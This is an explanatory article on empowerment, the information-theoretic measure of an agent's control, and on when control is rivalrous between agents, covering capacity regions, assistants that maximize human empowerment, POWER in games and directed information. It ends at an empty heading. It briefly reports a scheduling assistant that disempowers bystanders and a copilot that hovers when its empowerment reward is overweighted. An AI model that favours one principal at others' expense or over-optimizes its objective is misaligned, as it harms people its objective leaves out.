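# Rivalrous control: how one agent's gain in empowerment can shrink another's in a shared environment

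## What is empowerment, and when is control over a shared environment rivalrous?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes later. The agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as a person, a bacterium or a robot. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure as a general motive for animals and machines that have no particular task. Later authors have also used it to quantify how much power people hold in a world they share with artificial agents. When two agents share an environment, their control can be rivalrous, meaning that a change that gives one agent more control leaves the other with less.

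### From options to bits

Klyubin and colleagues started from seemingly unrelated quantities that all give an agent more options as they increase: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank, and the balance in a person's bank account. Players of the board game Othello use the same idea when they prefer positions with high mobility, meaning that many moves are open to them.

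Counting actions is a poor way to measure control outside board games. Ten buttons that all ring the same bell give their owner no more control than one button does. A button that only sometimes rings the bell gives less control than one that always does, even though the number of actions is the same.

Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication over noisy lines, deals with both cases. A channel, in this theory, is a table of probabilities: for each signal that a sender puts in, how likely each possible signal is to come out. Klyubin and colleagues treat the environment as such a channel. The agent's action, or its sequence of actions over several steps, is the input, and the agent's later sensor reading is the output. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the output carries about the input:

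$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$ is the entropy of the outcome, or the uncertainty about it before the action is known. $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a person controls a lamp with two buttons, on and off, and presses each half the time. If the wiring is sound, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty before we know which button the person pressed and none after, so the actions carry 1 bit of information about the outcome. If the wiring reverses the command one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the actions carry 0.53 bits. If it reverses the command half the time, the actions carry no information, even though the person has the same two buttons and the lamp still goes on and off.

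Habits affect the result too. Someone who always presses "on" sends no information through a perfect lamp. To get at the situation and leave the habit out of it, Klyubin and colleagues take the largest mutual information over every possible way of choosing the action. That maximum is the channel capacity, and it is their definition of empowerment:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

An agent that seeks empowerment works out how much it could affect the world from each state, and heads for the states where it could affect more. The way of choosing actions that reaches the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, the agent does not act that way.

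In a deterministic world, each action has exactly one outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and only $H(S)$ remains to maximize. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, so an agent that can reach $N$ outcomes has $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes the agent can choose among. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a grid maze where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. In open space, the 25 possible two-step action sequences end on only 13 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is 3.7 bits. From a corner, they end on 6 squares, and its empowerment is 2.6 bits.

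An agent's empowerment in bits depends on what counts as an outcome and how far ahead one looks. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if the sensor registers only the visible page, and as two if it also registers the hands. Many later papers drop the sensor and measure influence over future states of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use the whole trajectory of states and let the person react to events along the way instead of fixing every action in advance. Both choices can raise the measured empowerment but cannot lower it.

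### Empowerment and effective empowerment

The maximum is hard to compute outside small environments because it ranges over policies (rules for choosing actions) that nobody has tried. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) therefore uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and future states under the policies that the person and the machine actually follow. Estimating it requires only samples of their behaviour.

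Empowerment and effective empowerment can differ widely. A driver who could go to any of eight places has an empowerment of 3 bits. If she always drives to work, her effective empowerment is zero, and if she tosses a coin to choose between two of the places, it is 1 bit. Her effective empowerment can never exceed her empowerment over the same period and outcomes, because empowerment is a maximum over policies that include the one she actually follows. Closing a road she never takes lowers her empowerment but doesn't change her effective empowerment, which can also rise through a change of habit when no new road has opened.

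*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses effective empowerment throughout, but illustrates it with an example that only works for empowerment. Two agents are in locked rooms, and one has a key. The paper credits the keyholder with more effective empowerment even if that agent never chooses to leave. The keyholder does have more empowerment, but a key it never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment.

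### Other agents in the channel

To write down how likely each outcome is, given one person's action, one has to assume something about what everybody else does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, whose setting is one human and one robot, average over the robot's actions:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

The human takes action $a_h$ in state $s$, the robot takes action $a_r$ with probability $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$, and $s'$ is the next state. The left-hand side is the human's channel for a single step, which depends on the robot's policy. Changing that policy can therefore change the human's empowerment, even if the layout of the environment stays the same.

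One agent can reduce another's empowerment by leaving it fewer outcomes to choose among, for instance by locking a door. It can also make the results of the other's actions unpredictable. A housemate who flips the lamp at random half the time has the same effect as the faulty wiring. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) model this second kind of reduction in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They treat other agents' actions as interference on each agent's channel, which reduces that agent's capacity to influence its own future state.

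### One car, two people

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) explains empowerment with the example of a car, which lets its driver reach more outcomes with a full tank than with an empty one. If two people share one car, control over it is rivalrous, because one person's use can reduce the outcomes the other can reach.

Ana and Ben share a house. Each can reach 2 places on foot and 8 by car. Nothing is random, so each person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places they can reach, which is 1 bit on foot and 3 bits with the car.

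| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has the car | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben has the car | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The car breaks down | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each has a car | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Each has a car, but Ana's takes up parking and Ben can drive to only 4 places | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Handing over the key moves 2 bits of empowerment from one person to the other and leaves the total at 4, while buying a second car raises the total. So whether control is rivalrous depends on which changes we consider. If the only possible changes are to who gets the one car, Ana and Ben's control is rivalrous, because any change that raises Ana's empowerment lowers Ben's.

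Control can be rivalrous to different degrees. Allocating the single car is a case of zero-sum control, in which one agent loses every bit that the other gains. Control is independent if Ben has a car and Ana buys one too, since she gains 2 bits and his empowerment does not change. The parking problem makes her purchase partly rivalrous, because she still gains 2 bits but Ben loses 1.

One agent's loss can also exceed the other's gain. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a car, and Ana parks across Ben's drive because parking there lets her reach a ninth place. Her empowerment rises from 3 bits to 3.17, while Ben is back on foot and his falls from 3 to 1. Information theorists call the set of all pairs of rates that two agents can achieve together a capacity region, and its boundary shows how far one rate must fall as the other rises.

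Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 2 places to 8 adds 2 bits, and so does going from 8 to 32. One agent can therefore gain exactly as many bits as another loses, even when the number of places gained is very different from the number lost.

### Conflicting goals and rival goods

None of these formulas contains a goal, so control can be rivalrous even when agents agree about what should happen. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the hall lamp on, and a single switch operates it. Whoever has the switch has 1 bit of control over the lamp, and the other has none. They can compete for the switch even though both would use it to turn the lamp on.

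Two agents' goals can also conflict when neither agent reduces the other's control. For example, two neighbours might each paint their own house and hate the other's colour. Each can still choose from as many colours as before, so neither neighbour's choice affects the other's control over their own house.

Economists call a good "rival" if one person's use of it leaves less for others. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* includes knowledge and street lighting among its non-rival goods. A street light helps a passer-by just as much if someone else walked under it earlier. Any number of people can see by the light at once, but control over it can be rival because it has only one setting at a time. If one person has the only switch, the others cannot choose the setting.

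A good can also be rival in use when control over its division is not rivalrous. Bread is rival in use, since nobody can eat a slice that someone else has eaten. But if an official hands out fixed rations to two people and neither can affect the shares, neither has any control over the division that the other could take away.

### Empowerment as a way to help people

Rivalrous control became a practical concern once researchers proposed empowerment as an objective for assistants. An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants, and a wrong guess can do harm. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed an assistant that learns to raise the person's empowerment without guessing their goal, reasoning that someone with more control can more easily reach whatever goal they have.

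In one example, a robot operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer the person's goal, it mistakenly settles on door B. If it instead maximizes the person's empowerment, it opens both B and C. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where heavy blocks hemmed in a person at the centre of a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. Over 100 trials, the empowerment assistant got the person to the goal every time, in 4.8 steps on average. Goal inference also succeeded every time, in 2.57 steps on average, when it had two candidate goals including the true one. When the true goal was not a candidate, its success rate fell to 55%, because the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal.

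The team then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's training included an empowerment reward, and in 17% when it did not. The reward approximated empowerment with little computation, using the spread of the lander's final positions over 10 random simulations. When the reward was weighted too heavily, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented it from landing. The case for empowerment is therefore strongest where goals are hard to guess, but even there it can be given too much weight.

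Myers and colleagues extended the idea to larger environments, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated cook in place of a person. In one cramped kitchen, the cook and their assistant scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the earlier method of Du and colleagues. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that the person can eventually reach every state.

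Both studies paired one assistant with one person. Myers and colleagues say so and warn practitioners to be careful about whose empowerment they maximize. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Heitzig and Potham wrote that the empowerment literature still left out, among other things, the aggregation of several people's control.

If Ana lives alone, an assistant that fetches her the car adds 2 bits to her empowerment and reduces nobody else's. If Ben lives there too and had the car that morning, the assistant's objective is the same and doesn't include the 2 bits he loses. Yang and colleagues call such a loss bystander disempowerment. In their office example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work.

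## How much must one agent lose when another gains?

When Ana parked across Ben's drive, she gained 0.17 bits of empowerment and he lost 2. On a different street, the amounts would have been different. To find how two agents can best divide control over an environment, we need a model in which both act at once. Information theorists have studied such a model, the multiple-access channel, since the early 1960s. In it, several senders, such as phones, transmit to one receiver, such as a mast, and their signals mix on the way.

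Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, put two agents in the place of the senders and the next state of the environment in the place of the receiver. Agent A takes an action $a$ while agent B takes an action $b$, and a table $p(r \mid a, b)$ lists how likely each resulting state $r$ is. Both agents then see the whole of that state. Any trace of what either of them did has to pass through it, so the two agents' information competes for room there. (In the interference channel, which Shah and colleagues use, each agent has a receiver of its own.)

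### Dividing the bits

Suppose a room has two radiators, and Ana controls one and Ben the other. The room is cold if both radiators are off, mild if one is on and warm if both are. As long as Ben leaves his radiator off, Ana can choose between cold and mild, so she has 1 bit of control. Ben also has 1 bit if Ana leaves hers alone. But they cannot both have 1 bit at once, because three temperatures cannot carry 2 bits. If each of them tosses a coin to set their radiator, the room is cold a quarter of the time, mild half the time and warm a quarter of the time, so the temperature carries 1.5 bits.

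The capacity region expresses such limits for any environment. If A and B choose their actions independently, the rates $R_A$ and $R_B$, in bits per step, must satisfy

$$R_A \le I(A;R \mid B)$$

$$R_B \le I(B;R \mid A)$$

$$R_A + R_B \le I(A,B;R)$$

Here $I(A;R \mid B)$ is the information that A's action carries to an observer who already knows what B did. The first two inequalities limit each agent's rate separately, and the third limits the sum of their rates to the information the two actions carry together. Each pair of policies has its own set of permitted rates. The capacity region contains all these sets and every average the agents can reach by switching between them. As *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) recounts, Ahlswede and Liao established this region in the early 1970s, and finding it is one of the few problems with several senders or receivers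 that have been completely solved.

For the radiators, the limits are 1 bit for Ana, 1 bit for Ben and 1.5 bits for the two together. If Ben has his full bit, Ana can have at most 0.5, and vice versa. Between those two divisions, whatever one gains, the other loses. But if Ana has less than 0.5 bits, she can rise to 0.5 without Ben losing any. Control over the room's temperature is therefore rivalrous over only part of its range.

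We can check Ana's 0.5 bits directly. If Ben tosses a coin, a cold room reveals that Ana's radiator is off and a warm one that it is on, but a mild room reveals nothing, and the room is mild half the time. More generally, Ben's activity costs Ana

$$I(A;R \mid B) - I(A;R)$$

bits, the difference between what her action carries to someone who knows his action and what it carries to someone who doesn't. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, calls this quantity synergy. When the two agents choose independently, it is never negative, and it comes to the same number of bits for both of them.

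The region gives a generous measure of the agents' control because it assumes a receiver who can work out both signals. Ana has to act before she knows what Ben is doing, so Capdepuy also draws a region from the senders' side, with $I(A;R)$ in place of $I(A;R \mid B)$. By this measure, Ana and Ben have 0.5 bits each when both toss coins, although their two actions together carry 1.5 bits. Only someone who already knows one of the actions can recover the remaining half bit. The third inequality therefore sets only an upper limit on the sum of the agents' separate shares, which can fall below it.

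### From two lamps to one

Capdepuy and colleagues sort environments into three classes. In the simplest, called non-interfering, each agent's actions affect a separate part of the state. If Ana and Ben have a lamp each and the state records both lamps, there are four possible outcomes, or 2 bits in total. Each agent has 1 bit whatever the other does, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Coordination can only lower the total. If Ben copies Ana, for example, the two lamps together carry 1 bit instead of 2.

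Now give them one lamp with two switches, like the light on a staircase, where flipping either switch changes the lamp. Engineers call this rule XOR. Each switch alone is good for 1 bit, but the lamp has only two settings, so the two rates must share 1 bit:

$$R_A + R_B \le 1$$

Control here is zero-sum along the whole boundary. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana has 1 bit of control. If he flips it unpredictably, he acts like faulty wiring, and she loses exactly the entropy of his flips, which is her whole bit if he flips it half the time. If both flip at random, neither has any control, even though their actions together determine whether the lamp is on. Only someone who knows one agent's action can infer the other's from the lamp.

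On the staircase, Ben takes control from Ana by being unpredictable. Lecture notes from MIT describe a channel where he can do it without changing his input. The channel's output is the product of two binary inputs, like a lamp wired to two switches in series, which lights only if both are on. Ana has 1 bit of control if Ben leaves his switch on and none if he leaves it off. Their combined control can never exceed 1 bit, even if they cooperate.

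Capdepuy and colleagues call the XOR channel "weakly interfering", even though one agent's gain is entirely the other's loss, because the pair could not carry more information by correlating their actions. The lamp on the staircase has only two settings, so it cannot carry more than 1 bit. In a strongly interfering channel, correlated actions could carry more information than independent ones.

The "totalistic" channel is an example of strong interference. It works like a vote with a random tie-break. Ana and Ben each vote for the lamp to be on or off. If they agree, they get what they voted for, and if they disagree, a coin toss decides.

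Suppose Ben always votes "off". If Ana votes "off" too, the lamp is certainly off. If she votes "on", it comes on half the time. Let $x$ be the probability that she votes "on". The lamp is then on with probability $x/2$, so the uncertainty about it is $h(x/2)$, where

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Once we know Ana's vote, 1 bit of uncertainty remains if she voted "on" and none if she voted "off", which averages to $x$. Her vote therefore carries

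$$I(A;R) = h(x/2) - x$$

To find the maximum, we set the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1 - x/2}{x/2} - 1 = 0$$

The fraction must equal 4, so $x/2 = 1/5$ and $x = 2/5$. Ana's empowerment is then $h(1/5) - 2/5 = 0.722 - 0.4 = 0.322$ bits. Communication engineers call this the Z-channel, and Imperial College London's *Information Theory Problem Sheet 3* (2009) gives the same derivation. Ana does best by voting "on" less than half the time, because the result of that vote is noisy.

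If Ben tosses a coin for his vote, the lamp follows Ana's vote three times in four, so her empowerment falls by 0.13 bits to $1 - h(1/4) = 0.19$ bits. If she tosses a coin as well, Ben also has 0.19 bits, so he has gained more than she lost. Their separate shares add up to more than either could have alone, whereas two people acting at random on the staircase eliminated each other's control.

| Environment | A's bits if B holds still | A's bits if B acts at random | Total carried by independent actions | Total carried by coordinated actions |
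|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One lamp, two switches (XOR) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two radiators | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Vote with coin toss (totalistic) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1 |

### Two agents in a corridor

Capdepuy and colleagues also tried a case where interference comes from ordinary movement, rather than from built-in rules as with the lamps and votes. They placed two agents on a line of tiles and let each move once, at the same time. The agents cannot share a tile, so an agent that walks into the other stays where it is unless the other moves out of the way. If both head for the same empty tile, a coin toss decides which gets it. The agents start either next to each other or with one or two empty tiles between them. In one version they can only step left or right, and in the other they can also stay where they are.

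| Starting position | Left and right only | With "stay", independent actions | With "stay", coordinated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 bits | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One tile apart | 2 bits | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
| Two tiles apart | 2 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

When the only actions are left and right, the agents never reduce each other's control, even when they are touching and can collide. Suppose A stands immediately to the left of B. They can both step left, both step right, step apart, or push against each other and stay put. Although a collision limits where an agent can go, these four pairs of actions lead to four different arrangements, so anyone who sees the final positions can tell what each agent did.

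Adding "stay" changes this because staying has the same result as a failed push. When the agents are touching, four of the nine possible pairs of actions leave both agents where they started: both stay, both push, or either one pushes while the other stays. The nine pairs therefore lead to only six arrangements, which gives $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits.

Independent agents cannot quite reach that figure; their maximum is 2.5 bits. For all six arrangements to be equally likely, each agent would have to step away half the time, but both would have to step away together only one time in six. If they decide independently, both step away one time in four.

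With one empty tile between them, the agents can reach eight arrangements, or 3 bits. If both step into the gap, the coin toss produces one of two arrangements that they could also have reached without a collision, so this pair of actions adds no new arrangement. Coordinated agents can avoid it, but independent agents who each step inward some of the time cannot, and they get 2.92 bits. With two empty tiles between them, the agents cannot step into the same tile, all nine pairs of actions end differently, and each agent has its full $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

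The added action moves the two closer positions from the non-interfering class to the strongly interfering one, because B's choice now affects A's control. When the agents are touching and B steps away, an observer can tell all three of A's actions apart, and A can have 1.58 bits of empowerment. When B stays or pushes, A's "stay" and "push" have the same result, and A can have only 1 bit.

Yet both agents are better off with the extra action, "stay". In the touching position, each agent's share rises from 1 bit to 1.25 bits. The agents began to interfere with each other because they gained options that overlap, and removing "stay" to prevent the conflict would leave both with less control.

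For B to go from 1.25 bits to the full 1.58, A would have to step away every time. An agent that always does the same thing conveys no information, so A would lose all of its 1.25 bits for B to gain the last third of a bit.

### Taking turns and acting together

On the staircase, Ana and Ben can share the lamp fairly by taking turns. On even dates Ben leaves his switch alone, and on odd dates Ana leaves hers alone. Each has 1 bit on half the days, an average of 0.5, and together they use the lamp's whole capacity. If they had no calendar, each would have to flip rarely to avoid scrambling the other's signal. The best equal split would then be about 0.21 bits each, with each flipping about 12% of the time.

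The calendar is an example of what Capdepuy and colleagues call common information, written $C$. It is anything both agents can consult before they act. The authors do not credit the agents with what $C$ already reveals, so they count only "original" information:

$$I(A,B;R \mid C)$$

They prove that no amount of common information raises the maximum of this total. On any one date on the calendar, Ana and Ben make their remaining decisions independently, so their actions cannot carry more original information than those of two people who never had a calendar. The average over all dates cannot be higher than the best date. A shared signal can still make new divisions of control possible, such as the even split on the staircase.

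Taking turns is not always the best way to share control. In the vote, Ana and Ben average 0.16 bits each if they alternate and the idle one always votes "off", but 0.19 bits each if both toss coins every night. A common signal such as a calendar still helps somewhat when the shares are unequal. If Ben votes "off" every other night and both toss coins on the rest, Ana has about 0.26 bits and Ben 0.09. Without a calendar, Ana could have only about 0.23 bits if Ben had 0.09. For the radiators, Capdepuy found that a common signal did not extend the range of possible shares at all.

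In the last column of the first table, coordinated votes carry 1 bit and independent votes only 0.5, which is consistent with the proof. To get that 1 bit, Ana and Ben must always vote the same way, so something must tell them both how to vote. If a third housemate, Cleo, tells them every evening, the lamp does what Cleo wants. The whole bit is then hers, because Ana and Ben's votes add no information beyond her instructions.

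The result would be different if one person cast both votes. Capdepuy and colleagues use the same model for a single agent with two actuators, such as two hands. The source of coordination is then inside the agent, so the whole bit counts as that agent's own. Whether coordination increases control therefore depends on whom we count as the agent. Coordination can increase the control of a team that acts as a single agent, even when it adds nothing to the sum of the members' separate control.

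Cleo's instructions come from outside. A go-between can instead coordinate people based on what each is trying to convey, and then the extra information can be their own. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*, studied a facilitator who receives part of each sender's message and returns a limited number of bits to both. The senders can use those bits to correlate their signals and get more of their own messages through.

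Their result also clears up a puzzle that Capdepuy and colleagues left open. With two radiators, correlated actions carry 1.585 bits instead of 1.5, a gain of 0.085. To get this gain, Ana and Ben must make the same choice two times in three, which makes the mutual information between their actions only 0.082 bits. It seemed odd that the gain could exceed the information their actions shared, and Capdepuy and colleagues guessed that the shared information was somehow being used twice.

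Noorzad and colleagues proved that the gain normally exceeds the information used to coordinate the senders, at least when that information is small. Wherever correlated signals can carry more than independent ones, the gain starts out infinitely steep as a function of the bits the facilitator sends. In the radiator example, if Ana and Ben make the same choice 55% of the time instead of 50%, the mutual information between their actions is about 0.007 bits, but the temperature carries 0.043 bits more. For small correlations, the mutual information grows with the square of the correlation and the gain grows in proportion to the correlation, so the gain per bit of mutual information is largest when the correlation is smallest. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the $k$-user MAC* (2016) extends the result to a family of channels with more than two senders.

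To find out how large the gain from coordination could be, Capdepuy and colleagues sampled channels from a grid of about 1.5 million, each with two actions per agent and four possible outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the total, and in the vote it exactly doubled it. Capdepuy conjectured that doubling is the limit for channels of that size but could not prove it.

The limit does not hold for agents with many options. Suppose Ana and Ben each name one of 15 films, and the screen stays dark unless they name the same one. If they coordinate, they can choose among 16 outcomes, which is 4 bits. If they choose independently, the outcome carries less than 1.6 bits, whatever strategies they use.

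### One step, full view, two agents

Capdepuy and colleagues chose the simplest model they could and say it is unclear how far the results extend beyond it. The environment always starts from the same known state, the agents act once, and both see everything that happens. If an agent's sensors miss part of the state, the capacity region is only an upper limit, because sensors cannot pick up information that the state does not contain. Capdepuy and colleagues did not work out cases with more than two agents.

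They also assume that the common signal takes up no room in the environment. Over several steps, agents without a calendar would have to coordinate by sending signals through the environment, leaving less room for other information.

Agents may also end up with much less empowerment than they could have. Capdepuy tested this in an environment with two states, where A's action has more effect on the next state in one and B's has more effect in the other. Each agent chose the policy that gave it the most empowerment, given the other's policy. The only stable outcome left each with about 0.06 bits, although about 0.15 bits each was possible. In the state that favours A, A has 0.28 bits if B takes one action and 0.12 if B takes the other. B takes the action that leaves A with 0.12, because it makes a move to the state that favours B more likely. In that state, A does the same to B.

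## Is the total amount of control fixed?

The total amount of control was not fixed in the last of Capdepuy's environments, where both agents could have had more than they ended up with. Yet people often talk as if anyone who gains power must have taken it from someone else. A theorem about games, a conservation law in information theory and a "Law of Conservation of Liberty" in political philosophy all seem to support this view, but the constant or balance in each comes from assumptions about people's goals, how much they interact, or how to count control.

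### POWER in games

Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, worked with the AI researcher Alex Turner on a measure that, unlike empowerment, includes goals. They write it in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. POWER is roughly the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. For a single agent whose payoff function $R$ comes from some distribution $D$ of possible goals,

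$$\text{POWER} = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\max_a R(a)\right]$$

To calculate it, we draw a goal at random, find the best payoff the agent could get, and average over many draws.

When other people are involved, the best payoff also depends on them. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. If your colleagues carry out your every wish, you can get the best possible result, and if they sabotage you, the worst. More often they pursue goals of their own, which partly agree with yours. The definition therefore takes a list $\sigma$ of everybody's strategies as given:

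$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} u_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is player $i$'s goal, or "type", and $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff from action $a_i$ when the others follow their strategies $\sigma_{-i}$. The player's own strategy does not appear on the right-hand side, so POWER, like empowerment, depends on what a player could do rather than what they actually do.

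The theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same number $c$ whatever their goals and actions. In any such game,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}_i(\sigma) \ge c$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $\sigma$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is already the best reply to the others', for every goal the player might have. The proof is short. A player's best reply pays at least as much as their current strategy, so their POWER is at least their expected payoff. The expected payoffs add up to $c$. Any excess comes from players who could do better than they are doing.

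In matching pennies, Ana and Ben each show heads or tails. Ana wins 1 from Ben if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they differ, so $c = 0$. Suppose Ana shows heads with probability $p$ and Ben with probability $q$. Ana can expect $2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails, and her POWER is the larger of the two, $|2q - 1|$. Likewise, Ben's is $|2p - 1|$. The last column of the table gives each player's empowerment over whether the coins match.

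| Ana shows | Ben shows | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum | Empowerment (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit, 1 bit |
| Always heads | Coin toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits, 1 bit |
| Heads 3 times in 4 | Heads 3 times in 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 bits, 0.19 bits |
| Coin toss | Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits, 0 bits |

If both always show heads, Ana wins every round. Her POWER is 1, but so is Ben's, because he could win every round by switching to tails. Only one of them can win each round, but each player's POWER is calculated with the other's strategy held fixed. Adding the two therefore counts Ben's mistake twice, once as Ana's winnings and once as his own chance to do better. Stavrianos makes the same point with two chess beginners. Either could easily win by playing perfectly, but only one of them can win.

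Empowerment can be double-counted in the same way. Whether the coins match follows the XOR rule that governs the staircase lamp. Ana and Ben each have 1 bit of empowerment if the other leaves their switch alone. Adding these figures gives 2 bits, but the two cannot achieve that together because the capacity region allows them only 1 bit between them.

Turner told a reader who found the theorem obvious that he had at first expected the sum always to be constant. He had also considered measuring a player's POWER against the worst that everyone else could do. In matching pennies, that would give both players 0 however they played, since either can hold the other's average payoff to 0 by tossing a coin. The total would then be fixed, but only because the definition assumes the strongest possible opposition.

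### Why scarcity appears at equilibrium

In a constant-sum game, the players' POWER adds up to the constant only when everybody is playing as well as they can against the others, although Stavrianos titles the theorem "Conservation of power in constant-sum games". Improving your strategy doesn't change your own POWER, which depends on what the others do, but it can reduce theirs by taking away their chance to exploit your mistakes. When Ben tosses his coin instead of always showing heads, his own POWER stays the same and Ana's falls from 1 to 0.

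Stavrianos suggests from this that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. That would fit the earlier Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture, in which agents do not fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. The theorem supports this suggestion only in part, because it establishes the sum's final value but not how the sum changes before then. For example, if Ben switches from always showing heads to always showing tails while Ana keeps showing heads, he wins every round instead of losing every round. The sum is still 2, because Ana could exploit his tails as easily as his heads.

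Even at equilibrium, total POWER is constant only because the players' payoffs have a constant sum. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a lamp. Ana scores a point if her own lamp is on and loses one if Ben's is on, and Ben's score is always the negative of hers. Both leave their lamps on, and each has a POWER of 0. Ben then buys a second lamp that counts in the same way, so his POWER rises to 1 and Ana's falls to −1. But Ana's empowerment stays at 1 bit because she still controls her own lamp, while Ben's rises from 1 bit to 2.

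Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical payoffs, each has as much POWER as they would if everyone else did whatever suited that player best. Games would then lie on a spectrum, from opposed goals with a constant total POWER to identical goals with the largest total. Stavrianos hoped that some measure of how closely players' goals agree could cover the games in between.

The conjecture needs at least one more condition, even at equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben are meeting for dinner but can't call each other. Each gets 2 if they both go to the good restaurant, 1 if they both go to the bad one, and nothing if they miss each other. If both go to the bad one, neither can do better by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Each has a POWER of 1 there, but would have 2 if both went to the good restaurant. Sharing a goal lets both players' POWER rise together but doesn't guarantee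 it.

### Influence in both directions

The conservation law in information theory concerns two parties who exchange signals over time and can each influence what the other does next. The law does not involve payoffs.

Mutual information can't tell us who influences whom. Suppose Ana puts a coloured card on the kitchen table every morning and Ben puts one there every evening. If their records match, he may have been copying her, or she may have been copying his card from the evening before. In 1990, the information theorist James Massey introduced a measure that separates the two directions, called directed information. If $X_i$ is Ana's card on day $i$ and $Y_i$ is Ben's, the directed information from Ana to Ben over $n$ days is

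$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i}; Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits that Ana's cards so far give about Ben's card that day, to someone who already knows his earlier cards. Ben plays second, so his card can affect Ana only from the next day on:

$$I(Y_{1:n} \hookrightarrow X_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(Y_{1:i-1}; X_i \mid X_{1:i-1})$$

In 2005, Massey and Massey proved that the two directions add up to the ordinary mutual information between the records:

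$$I(X_{1:n}; Y_{1:n}) = I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) + I(Y_{1:n} \hookrightarrow X_{1:n})$$

The following example applies this conservation law to two days with red and blue cards, where "random" means a coin toss.

| What Ana and Ben do | Ana to Ben (bits) | Ben to Ana (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana chooses at random; Ben copies her on day 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
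| Ana copies Ben's first card on day 2; all other choices are random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana chooses at random; Ben copies her on both days | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both choose at random on day 1; on day 2 each shows the other's first card | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total amount of influence can change, because it measures how much the two agents have responded to each other. If they go from choosing at random to swapping colours on the second day, each gains 1 bit of influence over the other and neither loses any. But if we hold the total at 1 or 2 bits, more influence for one means less for the other.

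Abel and colleagues extended the law to any two stretches of time. If $S$ is a run of days for Ana's cards and $T$ a run of days for Ben's, then

$$I(X_S; Y_T \mid \text{past}) = I(X_S \to Y_T) + I(Y_T \hookrightarrow X_S)$$

where "past" stands for Ana's cards before $S$ and Ben's before $T$, which the law now takes as known. Otherwise an earlier event could look like influence. If Ana's card on Monday settles both her card on Wednesday and Ben's on Thursday, those two cards will agree, even though Wednesday's had no effect on Thursday's.

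### The mirror of empowerment

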